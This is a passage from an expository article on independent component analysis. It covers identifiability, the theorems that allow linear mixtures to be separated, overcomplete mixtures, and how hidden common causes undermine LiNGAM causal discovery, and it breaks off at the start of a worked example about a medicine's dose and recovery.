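# Independent component analysis: what it can identify, how hidden common causes break it, and how it connects to causal representation learning

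## Background: mixtures, causal models and identifiability

Independent component analysis (ICA) is a family of statistical methods for recovering unobserved signals from recordings that mix them. Jeanny Hérault and Christian Jutten invented it in 1985. The standard example is a crowded room where several people talk at once and several microphones record them. Every microphone picks up every voice, louder or softer depending on where the microphone stands. The goal is to recover the separate voices from the recordings alone, without knowing where the speakers stood or what they said.

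With two speakers and two microphones, and leaving out echoes and delays, the recordings at any moment are

x₁ = a₁₁s₁ + a₁₂s₂

x₂ = a₂₁s₁ + a₂₂s₂

or x = As for short. The voices s₁ and s₂ are the sources. ICA assumes that they are statistically independent, meaning that the value of one carries no information about the value of the other. The grid of loudness coefficients A is the mixing matrix. A microphone that distorts loud sounds does something more complicated than adding, and the equation then becomes x = f(s), where f is the mixing function.

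Because both f and s are unknown, it is not obvious that the recordings determine them. The volume and order of the sources cannot be recovered, since doubling s₁ and halving the coefficients that multiply it leaves the recordings unchanged, as does swapping the labels of the two speakers. These ambiguities matter little. A more serious problem is that a pair of false voices, each a blend of the two real ones, could fit the recordings equally well. For linear mixtures, the classical way to exclude such pairs is to assume that the sources are not Gaussian (do not follow the bell curve).

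Statisticians have since applied this theory to cause and effect, first to find which measured variables influence which, and more recently to find hidden variables that influence one another. The independence assumption is harder to justify here, because a cause and its effect are normally dependent, and so are two variables that share an unmeasured cause.

### Identifiability

A statistical model is a set of probability distributions P_θ, one for each value of a parameter θ. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, give the standard definition. A model is identifiable if equal distributions of the observations imply equal parameters:

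P_θ₁ = P_θ₂ implies θ₁ = θ₂.

Their example is a coin that comes up heads with probability θ. The long-run share of heads is θ, so the model is identifiable. It stops being identifiable if the coin is replaced by a computer program that draws a hidden number z from a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then prints heads if z is positive and tails otherwise. The probability of heads is now Φ(μ/σ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. A mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 1 gives heads about 84 per cent of the time, and so does a mean of 50 with a standard deviation of 50, so no number of outputs can distinguish the two. The outputs do determine the ratio μ/σ, so the model is identifiable up to a common rescaling of μ and σ, and setting σ to 1 makes it fully identifiable again. ICA similarly handles the unknown volume of the voices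 by setting the variance of every source to 1, although this leaves the sign undetermined.

For mixtures, the ambiguity is a transformation of the latent variables, which are all the unobserved variables in a model, whether or not they are independent. Suppose two models, with mixing functions f and f′, produce the same distribution of recordings. Applying f, which maps latent variables to recordings, and then the inverse of f′ gives h = f′⁻¹∘f, which maps the latent variables of the first model to those of the second. *Causal Component Analysis* (Liang, Kekić and colleagues, 2023) calls a model identifiable up to a set S of transformations if every such h belongs to S.

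A theorem is stronger when S is smaller. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) lists three standard choices of S. If S contains only reorderings and rescalings, each recovered track carries one voice at an unknown volume. If S also allows an unknown invertible distortion of each track, the voices are still separate but may sound distorted. If S contains every invertible affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a shift), each track may still contain a mixture of all the voices, and the theorem has only reduced a nonlinear mixture to a linear one.

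The latent variables z can't be identified without some restriction on the mixing function f or on the distribution of z. Moran and Aragam (2026), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning*, show this by rewriting f(z) as f(m⁻¹(m(z))), which is correct for any invertible function m. The latent variables m(z), mixed by f∘m⁻¹, therefore produce exactly the same data as z mixed by f. Ruling out an unwanted m requires an assumption under which either f∘m⁻¹ is not a permitted mixing function or m(z) does not have a permitted distribution. Several datasets with the same mixing function can help, because m(z) must then have a permitted distribution in every dataset.

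The definition compares exact distributions, so it assumes unlimited data. As Hyvärinen and colleagues stress, identifiability is a property of the model, not of the estimation method. No algorithm can recover μ from the coin tosses, and even an identifiable model may be too hard to estimate usefully from ten thousand samples. The gap between identifiability and practical estimation is wide when the latent variables cause one another. Lee, Jin and Aragam knew of only one earlier work with error bounds for such models under an unknown mixing function when they wrote *Beyond identifiability* (2026). That work covered only linear mixtures, and its bound shrinks as n^(−1/4) in the number of samples n, so halving the guaranteed error takes sixteen times the data.

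If x = As holds exactly and A is invertible, anyone who knows A can compute s. But if the microphones add noise, it may be possible to identify A and still recover the voices only approximately.

### Causal models and hidden common causes

A structural causal model, in the definition of *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022), gives each variable as a function of its direct causes and a noise term of its own. Take the activity X₁ of a regulator gene, the activity X₂ of a second gene, and a bodily trait X₃, each as a deviation from its average:

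X₁ := U₁

X₂ := X₁ + U₂

X₃ := X₁ + cX₂ + U₃

The sign := marks an assignment, in which the right-hand side produces the left, so the line cannot be rearranged like an ordinary equation. The noise terms U₁, U₂ and U₃ stand for all other influences. The model's causal graph has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, here X₁ → X₂, X₁ → X₃ and, unless c is zero, X₂ → X₃.

An intervention changes the equation of one variable and leaves the other equations unchanged. Forcing the second gene to a set level replaces the middle line with X₂ := x, and the arrow from X₁ to X₂ disappears. This is a perfect intervention, because it cuts X₂ off from its causes. A drug that only weakened the regulator's influence, so that X₂ := 0.3X₁ + U₂, would be a soft intervention. Usage varies. Liang and colleagues call this kind of intervention imperfect, and use "soft" for any intervention that leaves the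 variable random.

If X₁ is not measured, it is a hidden common cause, or confounder, of X₂ and X₃. *Causal discovery in heavy-tailed models* (2019) defines a common cause of two variables more precisely, as a variable with a directed path to each of them that does not pass through the other. Without the arrow X₁ → X₃, the regulator would affect the trait only through the second gene, so it would not be a common cause of X₂ and X₃.

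For example, let the three noise terms be independent Gaussians with variance 1, and let c = 0, so that the second gene has no effect on the trait. X₂ and X₃ then each have variance 2 and their covariance is 1, so a regression of the trait on the gene gives a slope of ½. A rival model with no hidden variable, in which the gene does affect the trait through X₃ := ½X₂ plus independent Gaussian noise of variance 3/2, produces the same joint distribution of X₂ and X₃. But setting the gene's activity to 2 raises the average trait by 1 in the rival model and leaves it unchanged in the model with the hidden cause. The effect of the gene on the trait is therefore not identifiable from these data.

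Causal sufficiency is the assumption that no hidden common causes exist. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* states it as the condition that the noise terms are jointly independent. In the gene example (still with c = 0), leaving X₁ out of the equations moves its influence into the noise. The noise of X₂ becomes X₁ + U₂ and the noise of X₃ becomes X₁ + U₃, so the two are now dependent. This matters for ICA because its causal applications treat the noise terms as the sources.

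Hidden common causes are hard to exclude even in a laboratory. *The Causal Chambers* (Gamella, Peters and Bühlmann, 2024) describes a small computer-controlled wind tunnel and a light tunnel, built to give researchers real data from systems with known causal structure. But changes in the outside atmospheric pressure still affect all the barometer readings at once.

Interventions also yield extra datasets. An environment, sometimes called a domain or a segment, is one of several datasets that share a mixing function or a causal mechanism but differ in the distribution of the latent variables. For example, if a laboratory switches off different genes in different batches of cells, the data from each batch form an environment. The survey *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (2023) uses a stricter definition, in which all environments share one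 mixing function and one structural causal model, they differ only through interventions on some of the model's equations, and the researcher does not know which ones.

### Three tasks

| Task | Observed | Hidden | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent component analysis | Mixtures x = f(s) | Independent sources s | The sources and the mixing function |
| Causal discovery | The causal variables themselves, perhaps not all of them | Noise terms and any hidden common causes | The graph among the observed variables |
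| Causal representation learning (CRL) | Mixtures x = f(z), such as the pixels of an image | Latent variables z that cause one another | The latent variables and their graph |

*Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) pointed out that most work on causality assumes the causal variables are already given. That may be reasonable for a table of blood tests, but not for a microscope image of a cell, because a drug acts on the cell and no single pixel represents what the drug changed. Causal representation learning (CRL) aims to find the variables and the causal relationships between them together.

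ICA is the special case of CRL in which the graph has no arrows. Liang and colleagues placed a problem between the two, in which the researcher knows the graph and has to find only the latent variables and the mechanisms that link them. Anything impossible in this problem is also impossible in CRL, where the researcher knows less, but positive results do not necessarily carry over.

Recovering the latent variables also does not imply recovering their graph, or vice versa. Moran and Aragam call the first statistical identifiability and the second causal identifiability. For example, the joint distribution of two dependent latent variables can be written as p(z₁)p(z₂|z₁) or as p(z₂)p(z₁|z₂), so knowing it exactly does not determine the direction of the arrow between them.

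### What each kind of evidence can show

A uniqueness proof shows that, under listed assumptions, every model that fits the exact distribution agrees with the true one up to a stated ambiguity. Whether real voices or genes satisfy those assumptions is a separate empirical question.

A counterexample consists of two models that meet the assumptions, produce the same distribution and give different answers. One counterexample refutes a general claim, but only under the assumptions it satisfies. Liang and colleagues give one for two independent latent variables and three datasets, one without intervention and one with an intervention on each variable. In a certain square, all three densities are flat and equal. Rotating the points of a disc inside this square about the disc's centre, by an angle that depends on their distance from the centre, mixes the two variables but leaves all three distributions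 unchanged. Since more samples would not help, Liang and colleagues add the assumption that an intervention must change the slope of the variable's log-density almost everywhere, which excludes the shared flat square.

Translating one problem into another lets us apply theorems about one to the other. With c = 0, the gene equations become X₁ = U₁, X₂ = U₁ + U₂ and X₃ = U₁ + U₃, which is a linear mixture with the noise terms as sources. LiNGAM, the linear non-Gaussian acyclic model, relies on this step. Ambiguities carry over too, and one that is harmless in one problem may prevent us from solving the other. For example, a listener doesn't need the separated voices in any particular order, but a causal analyst has to match each noise term to its variable. The method in *Causal Discovery for Linear Models with Latent Confounding* (2026) uses recovered latent variables as a step towards a graph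 among observed ones, but this step fails when the data consist of several views of the same latent variables. Each view generally has its own mixing function, and the order and scale of the recovered variables may differ between views.

In a simulation, researchers generate the data themselves, so they can compare the recovered variables with the true ones. They can test whether an algorithm works on finite data when its assumptions hold, and how badly it does when they fail. However, a common score, the mean correlation coefficient, can be misleading. It pairs each recovered variable with a true one and averages the correlations, so a perfect score is 1. Joshi and colleagues computed it for artificial representations that blended the true variables, and it still reached 0.97 when the true variables were strongly correlated. Causally related variables are usually correlated, so this error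 is especially likely in CRL.

A test on a real system whose true variables are known removes the suspicion that the researcher built the answer into the data. In 2024 Gamella and colleagues varied the inputs of their two chambers independently and ran FastICA, a standard algorithm for linear ICA, on the sensor readings. It recovered the colour settings of a lamp from light sensors, where the mixing is roughly linear. Much as one would expect of a linear method, its estimate from air pressure, which depends nonlinearly on the fans and a hatch, was distorted, and its output from camera images bore little resemblance to the true settings.

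Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, tried CRL methods on the light tunnel, and one of them scored 0.89 on simulated images and 0.29 on real ones. They consider only negative results truly informative, because a method that fails on such a simple system will probably fail on harder ones, while success is little evidence that it will work on other systems. Preprocessing and network design drastically affected some of the methods, so a bad score may reflect the implementation. Nor can a bad score refute a theorem whose assumptions the light tunnel violates. Because the experimenters chose the causal relations among the inputs, the light tunnel tests assumptions about the mixing function but not those about the latent causal model.

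## Proofs that linear mixtures can be separated

### Why covariance is not enough

The covariance matrix is the simplest thing to compute from a set of microphone recordings. If every source has mean 0 and variance 1, the covariance matrix of the recordings x = As is AAᵀ. This matrix is symmetric, so n recordings give n(n + 1)/2 equations for the n² unknown coefficients of A. With two microphones and two speakers, there are three equations for four unknowns, which leaves one angle undetermined.

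Whitening isolates this angle by multiplying the recordings by the inverse square root of their covariance matrix, which makes them uncorrelated with variance 1. The whitened recordings are still a linear mixture of the same voices, x = Qs, but Q is now orthogonal (QQᵀ = I), so it can rotate or reflect the sources but not stretch them. In *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*, Forré (2026) counts n(n − 1)/2 remaining free parameters, so for ten sources whitening cuts the unknowns from 100 to 45. Covariance can't determine those 45, because rotating the whitened recordings leaves their covariance unchanged.

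If the sources are Gaussian, no other statistic helps either. The joint density of n independent standard Gaussian variables is proportional to exp(−‖s‖²/2). It depends only on the distance of s from the origin, which a rotation does not change, so the rotated variables are again independent standard Gaussians. A scatter plot of two such sources is a round cloud that looks the same after any rotation. Hyvärinen and colleagues trace this difficulty to classical factor analysis, where it is called factor rotation.

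### The theorems of Darmois, Skitovich and Comon

Rotating non-Gaussian sources destroys their independence. This follows from a theorem that Darmois proved in 1953 and Skitovich in 1954. *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis* (Wang and Seigal, 2024) states it for two weighted sums, Σλᵢsᵢ and Σμᵢsᵢ, of independent, non-constant variables s₁, …, sₙ. If the two sums are independent, then every sᵢ with non-zero weight in both is Gaussian.

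The proof, which Garrote-López and Stephenson (2024), in *Cumulant Tensors in Partitioned Independent Component Analysis*, write out in full, works with characteristic functions, the expectations E[exp(its)] as functions of t. Let ψᵢ be the logarithm of the characteristic function of sᵢ. Independence of the two sums then means that Σψᵢ(λᵢu + μᵢv) equals a function of u plus a function of v, at least for small u and v. Shift u and v slightly, in such a way that the argument of one ψᵢ stays the same, and subtract the old equation from the new one. That term disappears. Repeating this removes all the terms but one, and some repeated difference of the survivor is zero, so it must be a polynomial. A theorem that Marcinkiewicz published in 1939 completes the argument, because the exponential of a polynomial can be a characteristic function only if the polynomial has degree at most two, and then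 the variable is Gaussian. (Sources with the same ratio of λ to μ share an argument. They need one more theorem, Cramér's, by which a Gaussian sum of independent variables has only Gaussian parts.)

Pierre Comon applied this to source separation in 1994. Suppose that at most one source is Gaussian, and let y = Qs for an orthogonal matrix Q. Comon proved that the components of y are independent only if Q is a signed permutation, a matrix that can reorder the sources and flip their signs. Any rotation that makes the whitened recordings independent therefore recovers the sources, up to order and sign.

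This follows from the Darmois–Skitovich theorem. If the column of Q that multiplies a source has more than one non-zero entry, that source appears in more than one component of y. These components are independent, so the theorem implies that the source is Gaussian. At most one source is Gaussian, so at least n − 1 columns have a single non-zero entry, which is ±1, and these entries are all in different rows. The last column is orthogonal to the others, so it can be non-zero only in the remaining row, and it too has a single non-zero entry.

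The proof compares only two components of y at a time, so pairwise independence of the recovered signals is enough, even though it is generally weaker than mutual independence. At most one source can be Gaussian, because the joint distribution of two independent Gaussian sources with unit variance is rotationally symmetric, so the sources cannot be distinguished from rotated mixtures of them.

### A proof by second derivatives

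Hyvärinen and colleagues give a shorter proof of Comon's result, but assume that the sources have finite variance and that their log-densities have continuous second derivatives. Again let y = Qs have independent components, and let pᵢ be the density of sᵢ and qᵢ the i-th column of Q, so that sᵢ = qᵢᵀy.

1. The log-density of y is log p(y) = Σ log pᵢ(qᵢᵀy). The determinant of Q is ±1 and adds nothing.
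2. Because the components of y are independent, log p(y) is also a sum of functions of one component each. Differentiating it with respect to two different components therefore gives zero.
3. In matrix form, the second derivatives are QDQᵀ = C. Here D is diagonal with entries dᵢ = (log pᵢ)″(sᵢ), and by step 2 C is diagonal too.
4. This equation is an eigenvalue decomposition of C, with eigenvectors qᵢ and eigenvalues dᵢ. If the eigenvalues are all different, the eigenvectors are unique up to order and sign. Those of a diagonal matrix with distinct entries are the coordinate axes, so each qᵢ has a single non-zero entry, ±1.

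We still need to find a point where the eigenvalues dᵢ differ. For a standard Gaussian, (log p)″ is −1 everywhere, and only Gaussian densities have a constant (log p)″. For any other source, (log p)″ takes an interval of values, so we can choose a point s at which all the dᵢ are distinct. This works even with one Gaussian source, because we can choose s so that the other eigenvalues are not −1. But two Gaussian sources share the eigenvalue −1 at every point, so their eigenvectors can be rotated freely in the plane they span.

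The smoothness assumption excludes some ordinary distributions. A uniform density is flat inside its interval, which makes dᵢ zero for every uniform source, and it jumps at the edges, where the derivative does not exist. Comon's theorem still covers uniform sources. Hyvärinen and colleagues point out that the same steps work with characteristic functions in place of densities, so the short proof can be repaired.

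### Worked example: two uniform sources

Let s₁ and s₂ be independent and uniform between −√3 and √3, which gives them variance 1. Their scatter plot fills a square, and the whitened recordings fill the same square turned by an unknown angle. To find the angle, take the combination

y = s₁ cos θ + s₂ sin θ

and vary θ. The variance of y is 1 for every θ, so we need a higher moment. For a variable with mean 0 and variance 1, the excess kurtosis is E[y⁴] − 3. It is 0 for a Gaussian and −1.2 for a uniform variable, whose fourth moment is 1.8. Expanding the fourth power gives

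E[y⁴] = 1.8(cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ) + 6 cos²θ sin²θ.

Since cos²θ + sin²θ = 1, the number 3 equals 3(cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ) + 6 cos²θ sin²θ. Subtracting it leaves an excess kurtosis of −1.2(cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ).

| θ | Combination | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | s₁ | −1.2 |
| 22.5° | mostly s₁ | −0.9 |
| 45° | equal parts | −0.6 |
| 67.5° | mostly s₂ | −0.9 |
| 90° | s₂ | −1.2 |

The analyst does not know θ, but can try every direction in the whitened data and keep those with the lowest excess kurtosis. A full turn contains four such directions, which correspond to s₁, s₂, −s₁ and −s₂. The equal mixture is the closest to Gaussian, in line with the central limit theorem, by which sums of many independent variables tend towards a Gaussian distribution.

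Forré proves the general version. If independent sources have unit variance, the excess kurtosis of a unit-variance combination is never larger in absolute value than the largest among the sources, and it reaches that value only at a source. However, kurtosis cannot separate some non-Gaussian sources. For example, a variable that equals 0 with probability 2/3 and ±a with probability 1/6 each is not Gaussian but has an excess kurtosis of 0. For two such sources the kurtosis curve is flat, but the data still determine them by Comon's theorem, so a method based on another statistic could succeed. Nearly Gaussian sources are difficult in practice because their excess kurtosis is usually small. If two sources have the same excess kurtosis, the curve varies by only half of that value, and random error in a small sample can hide its extremes.

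### What remains undetermined

Comon's theorem leaves only the order, sign and scale of the sources undetermined. If several sources are Gaussian, only those sources cannot be separated from one another. For example, suppose that five microphones record three non-Gaussian voices and two Gaussian hums. By a theorem in a 1973 monograph by Kagan, Linnik and Rao, for which Forré gives a self-contained proof, any column of the mixing matrix A that two solutions do not share must belong to a Gaussian source. The data therefore determine the three columns for the voices, up to order and scale. Once the recordings are whitened, the data also determine the voices themselves. The two hums are known only up to a rotation in their plane.

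The limit of one Gaussian source applies to real-valued signals. *Complex Random Vectors and ICA Models*, by Eriksson and Koivunen, gives a weaker condition for complex-valued signals, which are common in wireless receivers. Each source has a circularity coefficient between 0 and 1, which measures how unequal the variances of its real and imaginary parts are once the signal has been rotated to make the two parts uncorrelated. If there are at least as many mixtures as sources and the columns of A are linearly independent, the sources can be separated as long as no two Gaussian sources have the same coefficient. Even a mixture of only Gaussian sources may then be separable. Multiplying by a complex number rotates and scales the real and imaginary parts together, so fewer transformations can make one set of sources look like another.

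### Gaussian measurement noise

Real microphones also add noise. Forré models this as x = As + e, where e is Gaussian noise that is independent of the sources but may be correlated between microphones. Whitening no longer produces an orthogonal mixing matrix, because the covariance of the recordings is now AAᵀ plus an unknown noise covariance. Cumulants are combinations of moments that add up when independent variables are added. For a variable with unit variance, the fourth cumulant is the excess kurtosis. All cumulants of a Gaussian beyond the second are zero, so the noise changes the covariance of the recordings but not their higher cumulants.

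If no source is Gaussian and no two columns of A are proportional, the distribution of x still determines A up to the order and scale of its columns, but it does not fully determine the distributions of the sources. For example, suppose a single microphone records r + g, where r is +1 or −1 with equal probability and g is Gaussian. The source could be r, with g as noise, or it could be r + g, with no noise.

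To rule this out, Forré requires the sources to be Gaussian-free. A variable is Gaussian-free if it cannot be written as the sum of a non-constant Gaussian and another variable independent of it. Bounded variables (such as the uniform) and one-sided variables (such as the exponential) are Gaussian-free, and so are variables with the heavy-tailed Laplace, Cauchy and Student distributions. The sum r + g is neither Gaussian nor Gaussian-free. If the sources are Gaussian-free and the columns of A are linearly independent, the data determine the noise covariance, and they determine A and the source distributions up to order, scale and shift.

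Requiring Gaussian-free sources does not limit the data we can describe, because Forré also proves that every random variable splits, uniquely up to a shift, into a Gaussian-free part and an independent Gaussian part. By convention, the theorem treats anything Gaussian as noise, even if it was really a component of a voice. The theorem does not cover non-Gaussian noise.

### More sources than observations

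ICA is overcomplete if there are more sources than observed variables. Suppose that two microphones record three voices:

x₁ = s₁ + s₃

x₂ = s₂ + s₃

Adding any number t to s₁ and s₂ and subtracting it from s₃ leaves both recordings unchanged. So nobody can compute the three voices from the two recordings, even if they know the mixing matrix. Eriksson and Koivunen prove that separation always requires at least as many mixtures as sources.

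The mixing matrix may still be identifiable. In 2004 the same two researchers proved that, for real-valued signals with no Gaussian source, the data determine A up to the order and scale of its columns exactly when no two columns are proportional. Wang and Seigal restate this theorem. Two people speaking from the same spot would have proportional columns, so the sum of their voices would behave like a single source. The theorem sets no limit on the number of sources, so it is useful in causal models, where a hidden cause adds a source without adding an observed variable.

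Even an identifiable mixing matrix may leave the source distributions open. Eriksson and Koivunen give an example with four sources:

x₁ = s₁ + s₃ + s₄

x₂ = s₂ + s₃ − s₄

Suppose s₃ contains an independent Gaussian part g₁, and s₄ an independent Gaussian part g₂ with the same variance. We can remove both and add g₁ + g₂ to s₁ and g₁ − g₂ to s₂ instead. These two combinations are independent because they are Gaussian and uncorrelated, so the new sources are still independent. The mixing matrix and the recordings stay the same, but all four sources have new distributions.

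Comon's theorem allows one Gaussian source, but in an overcomplete mixture, which has more sources than recordings, a single Gaussian source can make part of the mixing matrix unidentifiable. In a counterexample by Wang and Seigal, two microphones record three sources, of which only the third is Gaussian. The non-Gaussian sources have columns (1, 0) and (0, 1) in the mixing matrix. The Gaussian source's column can be either (1, 1) or (1, 2), and with suitable sources the two models produce the same recordings. This column can be inferred only from the covariance of the recordings, where the Gaussian source's contribution is hard to distinguish from the unknown variances of the other sources.

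Wang and Seigal turn this into an exact criterion. If no two columns aⱼ of A are proportional and one source may be Gaussian, then A is identifiable if and only if no linear combination of the matrices aⱼaⱼᵀ equals bbᵀ for a vector b that is not proportional to any aⱼ. The counterexample fails this criterion with b = (1, 2), since bbᵀ = −a₁a₁ᵀ + 2a₂a₂ᵀ + 2a₃a₃ᵀ. For almost every mixing matrix with n rows, the criterion holds if there are at most n(n − 1)/2 sources, so ten microphones suffice for 45 sources. With 46 sources, identifiability depends on the matrix. With more than 46, every matrix has some choice of sources that makes identification impossible.

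### Autocorrelation and changing variance

The proofs so far don't depend on the order of the samples. For time series, Hyvärinen and colleagues describe two other ways to determine the rotation, neither of which requires non-Gaussian sources. In 2001, Cardoso called these two and non-Gaussianity the "three easy routes" to linear ICA.

One proof uses autocorrelation, the correlation of a signal with its own past. A low hum changes slowly, so its current value predicts its value a millisecond later much better than a hiss's does. Because the sources are independent of one another at every delay, the covariance matrix between the whitened recordings at time t and at time t − τ equals QRQᵀ, where R is diagonal and contains the sources' autocorrelations at delay τ. As in the second-derivative proof, the columns of Q are eigenvectors, and they are unique up to order and sign if the eigenvalues,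 here the autocorrelations, all differ. Two sources with the same autocorrelation at every delay stay mixed unless some other property, such as non-Gaussianity, distinguishes them.

The other route uses variances that change over time, as when one speaker pauses while another goes on talking. Suppose two Gaussian sources both have variance 1 in the first minute, and the variance of s₁ rises to 4 in the second. If we whiten the recordings with the covariance of the first minute and apply the same transformation to the second, the cloud of points is round for the first minute and an ellipse for the second, and the ellipse's long axis points along s₁. This fails if the variances always rise and fall in proportion, because the cloud then only grows or shrinks. Several theorems on nonlinear mixtures also rely on changing distributions.

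### Independence between groups of sources

Sometimes only groups of sources are independent. A singer's voice and guitar depend on each other, but both are independent of a conversation at the next table. Independent subspace analysis, which Cardoso pioneered, looks for such groups. After whitening, it can at best recover the groups up to their order and an arbitrary rotation within each group, because mixing the voice and guitar with each other leaves them independent of the conversation.

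Independence between groups is not always enough to recover the groups. Eriksson and Koivunen consider two groups of two variables, one mixed from the independent variables r₁ and r₂ and the other from r₃ and r₄. Pairing r₁ with r₃ and r₂ with r₄ also produces two independent groups, but each combines parts of both original groups. Garrote-López and Stephenson give another example, with the groups (x₁, −x₁) and (x₂, −x₂). Each group varies along only one direction, so a matrix can mix the unused directions of the two groups while keeping the groups independent.

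Their positive theorem, which builds on work by Fabian Theis, excludes both cases with an assumption about the matrix that turns the true groups into the recovered ones. This matrix has one block for each pair of a true and a recovered group. If every block is either invertible or zero, and no group is Gaussian, then each recovered group is a rotated copy of one true group. The assumption is hard to justify in practice, because nobody observes the matrix, and regrouping r₁ to r₄ violates it with ordinary sources.

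Some dependent sources can be separated completely. Garrote-López and Stephenson show that the rotation within a group is determined up to order and sign if two conditions hold. The first is that the group's members are mean independent, which means that knowing the others does not change the expected value of any one of them. The second is that certain sums of their fourth-order cumulants differ. Two signals that grow loud and quiet together but whose signs are unrelated are mean independent, but a linear cause and its effect are not, because the expected value of the effect changes with the cause.

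## A counterexample: hidden common causes in linear models

### LiNGAM

In *A Linear Non-Gaussian Acyclic Model for Causal Discovery*, Shimizu, Hoyer and colleagues (2006) introduced LiNGAM, which uses ICA to find a causal graph. They assume that each observed variable is a linear function of its direct causes plus a noise term, that the causal graph has no cycles, and that the noise terms are non-Gaussian and independent of one another.

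Once we subtract the means, the model is

x = Bx + e

where the entry bᵢⱼ of B is the direct effect of xⱼ on xᵢ. Moving Bx to the left gives (I − B)x = e, and therefore

x = (I − B)⁻¹e.

This is the ICA equation x = As, with the noise terms as sources and A = (I − B)⁻¹. By Comon's theorem, the data determine A⁻¹ = I − B up to the order and scale of its rows. This matrix contains every direct effect, but the analyst still has to match each row to a variable.

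The absence of cycles determines the order of the rows. If we number the variables so that every cause comes before its effects, I − B has ones on the diagonal and zeros everywhere above it. Any other arrangement of the rows moves at least one row down, say from place i to place j. That row's j-th entry then lands on the diagonal, and it is zero because j is greater than i. So only the correct arrangement has no zero on the diagonal. The analyst can find this arrangement without knowing the causal order, because renumbering the variables moves rows and columns together and keeps the diagonal entries on the diagonal.

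A lecture by Zhang, in *Causal Discovery Based on Linear, Non-Gaussian Models*, includes an exercise with four variables, for which ICA returns these rows, in no meaningful order:

(0, 0.2, 0, 0.5)

(0.6, −0.4, 2, 0)

(1.5, 3, 0, 0)

(1.5, 0, 0, 0)

Only the second row has a non-zero third entry, so it must belong to x₃. Only (0, 0.2, 0, 0.5) has a non-zero fourth entry, so it belongs to x₄. Of the other two, only (1.5, 3, 0, 0) can belong to x₂, which leaves (1.5, 0, 0, 0) for x₁. Dividing each row by its diagonal entry gives I − B, and the causal model follows:

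x₁ = e₁

x₂ = −0.5x₁ + e₂

x₃ = −0.3x₁ + 0.2x₂ + e₃

x₄ = −0.4x₂ + e₄

LiNGAM does not need faithfulness, the assumption that causal influences along different paths do not cancel exactly. If the direct effect of x₁ on x₃ were 0.1 instead of −0.3, it would cancel the indirect effect through x₂, which is −0.5 × 0.2 = −0.1. The variables x₁ and x₃ would then be independent, but the 0.1 would still appear in B.

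With finite data, no estimated entry is exactly zero. The algorithm therefore chooses the row order that best avoids small diagonal entries, then removes arrows that are not statistically significant. In simulations by Shimizu and colleagues from 2006, with five variables and 10,000 samples, the algorithm found 97 per cent of the true arrows and left out 93 per cent of the absent ones. With ten variables and 1,000 samples, the figures were 81 and 78 per cent.

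Shimizu and colleagues also tried the algorithm on 22 real time series, such as share prices and monthly rainfall. They cut each series into short windows and treated the values in a window as separate variables, so the correct causal order was the order in time. The algorithm found this order in five series and the reverse order in nine. It found no effects in one series and gave no consistent answer in the other seven. Several assumptions may have failed at once. For a random walk, which the daily price of IBM shares resembled, Shimizu and colleagues expected either order. They also pointed out that cutting a series into windows creates hidden common causes. If each value depends on the two before it, the last value before the window influences both the first and the second value inside it.

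### Why the noise terms become dependent

Let f be a list of independent hidden variables, and let the matrix G contain their direct effects on the observed ones. The model becomes x = Bx + Gf + e, or

x = Bx + z, with z = Gf + e.

This has the same form as LiNGAM, except that two entries of z that share a hidden cause now contain the same source, as in the gene example. If that source is not Gaussian, the two entries are dependent by the Darmois–Skitovich theorem. *Causal Discovery for Linear Models with Latent Confounding* shows that hidden variables that cause one another lead to the same form, because we can first solve their equations to write them in terms of their independent noise.

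Gaussian hidden causes are an exception because their contributions can cancel. The same work gives the example z₁ = U₁ + U₂ and z₂ = U₁ − U₂, where U₁ and U₂ are independent Gaussians with equal variance. The two noise terms share both hidden causes but are independent. *Bayesian ICA for Causal Discovery* (2026) notes that a wrong causal order generally leaves dependent residuals too, so dependence does not prove that there is a hidden cause. An analyst who finds dependence under one order should therefore try the others before concluding that there is a hidden cause.

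The correct matrix I − B turns the observations into z, whose entries are dependent. ICA searches for a matrix that gives independent outputs, so its criterion does not favor I − B. When two variables have a non-Gaussian hidden common cause, no other unmixing matrix gives independent outputs either.

### The same model as overcomplete ICA

To see why, keep the noise terms independent and count the hidden variables as additional sources. In 2006, Hoyer, Shimizu and Kerminen, in *Estimation of linear, non-gaussian causal models*, used this description to turn causal discovery with hidden variables into overcomplete ICA. The sources are now e and f together, and solving for x gives

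x = (I − B)⁻¹e + (I − B)⁻¹Gf.

Each column of the mixing matrix corresponds to one source, which is either a hidden variable or the noise of an observed variable. The column lists that variable's total effects, direct and indirect, on all the observed variables.

Suppose x₁ has an effect β on x₂, and a hidden variable has direct effects α on x₁ and γ on x₂. The three columns of the mixing matrix are then (1, β) for the noise of x₁, (0, 1) for the noise of x₂ and (α, αβ + γ) for the hidden variable. Two of these columns are proportional only if α or γ is zero, in which case the hidden variable is not a common cause.

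Suppose that all three sources are non-Gaussian, and let y = wᵀx be any output with non-zero w. A source with column a has weight wᵀa in this output, which is zero only if a is perpendicular to w. In a plane, all vectors perpendicular to w lie on one line, and at most one of the three columns can lie on that line because no two columns are proportional. Each output therefore leaves out at most one source, so at least one of the three sources enters both outputs. Since that source is not Gaussian, the outputs are dependent.

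An ordinary ICA algorithm will still return two outputs, as nearly independent as it can make them, and LiNGAM will convert them into a causal direction and an estimated effect size. The covariance matrix of the two variables cannot reveal the hidden cause, because a model with an arrow in either direction can reproduce any such matrix. The overall test of fit that Shimizu and colleagues propose compares only covariances, so it cannot detect the hidden cause here, but a direct test for independence between the outputs can, given enough data.

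### A medicine that helps or harms

Overcomplete ICA allows for the extra source, but it may still leave the causal effect undetermined. Hoyer, Shimizu and Kerminen (2008) studied an example with one hidden variable Vₖ and two observed variables Vᵢ and Vⱼ, which Salehkaleybar, Ghassami and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Linear Non-Gaussian Causal Models in the Presence of Latent Variables*, also use. To give it numbers and a story, let Vᵢ be the dose of a medicine, Vⱼ a patient's recovery and Vₖ the severity of the illness, all as deviations from the average. Nobody recorded the severity. Doctors give sicker patients a higher dose, severity slows recovery, and the medicine helps:

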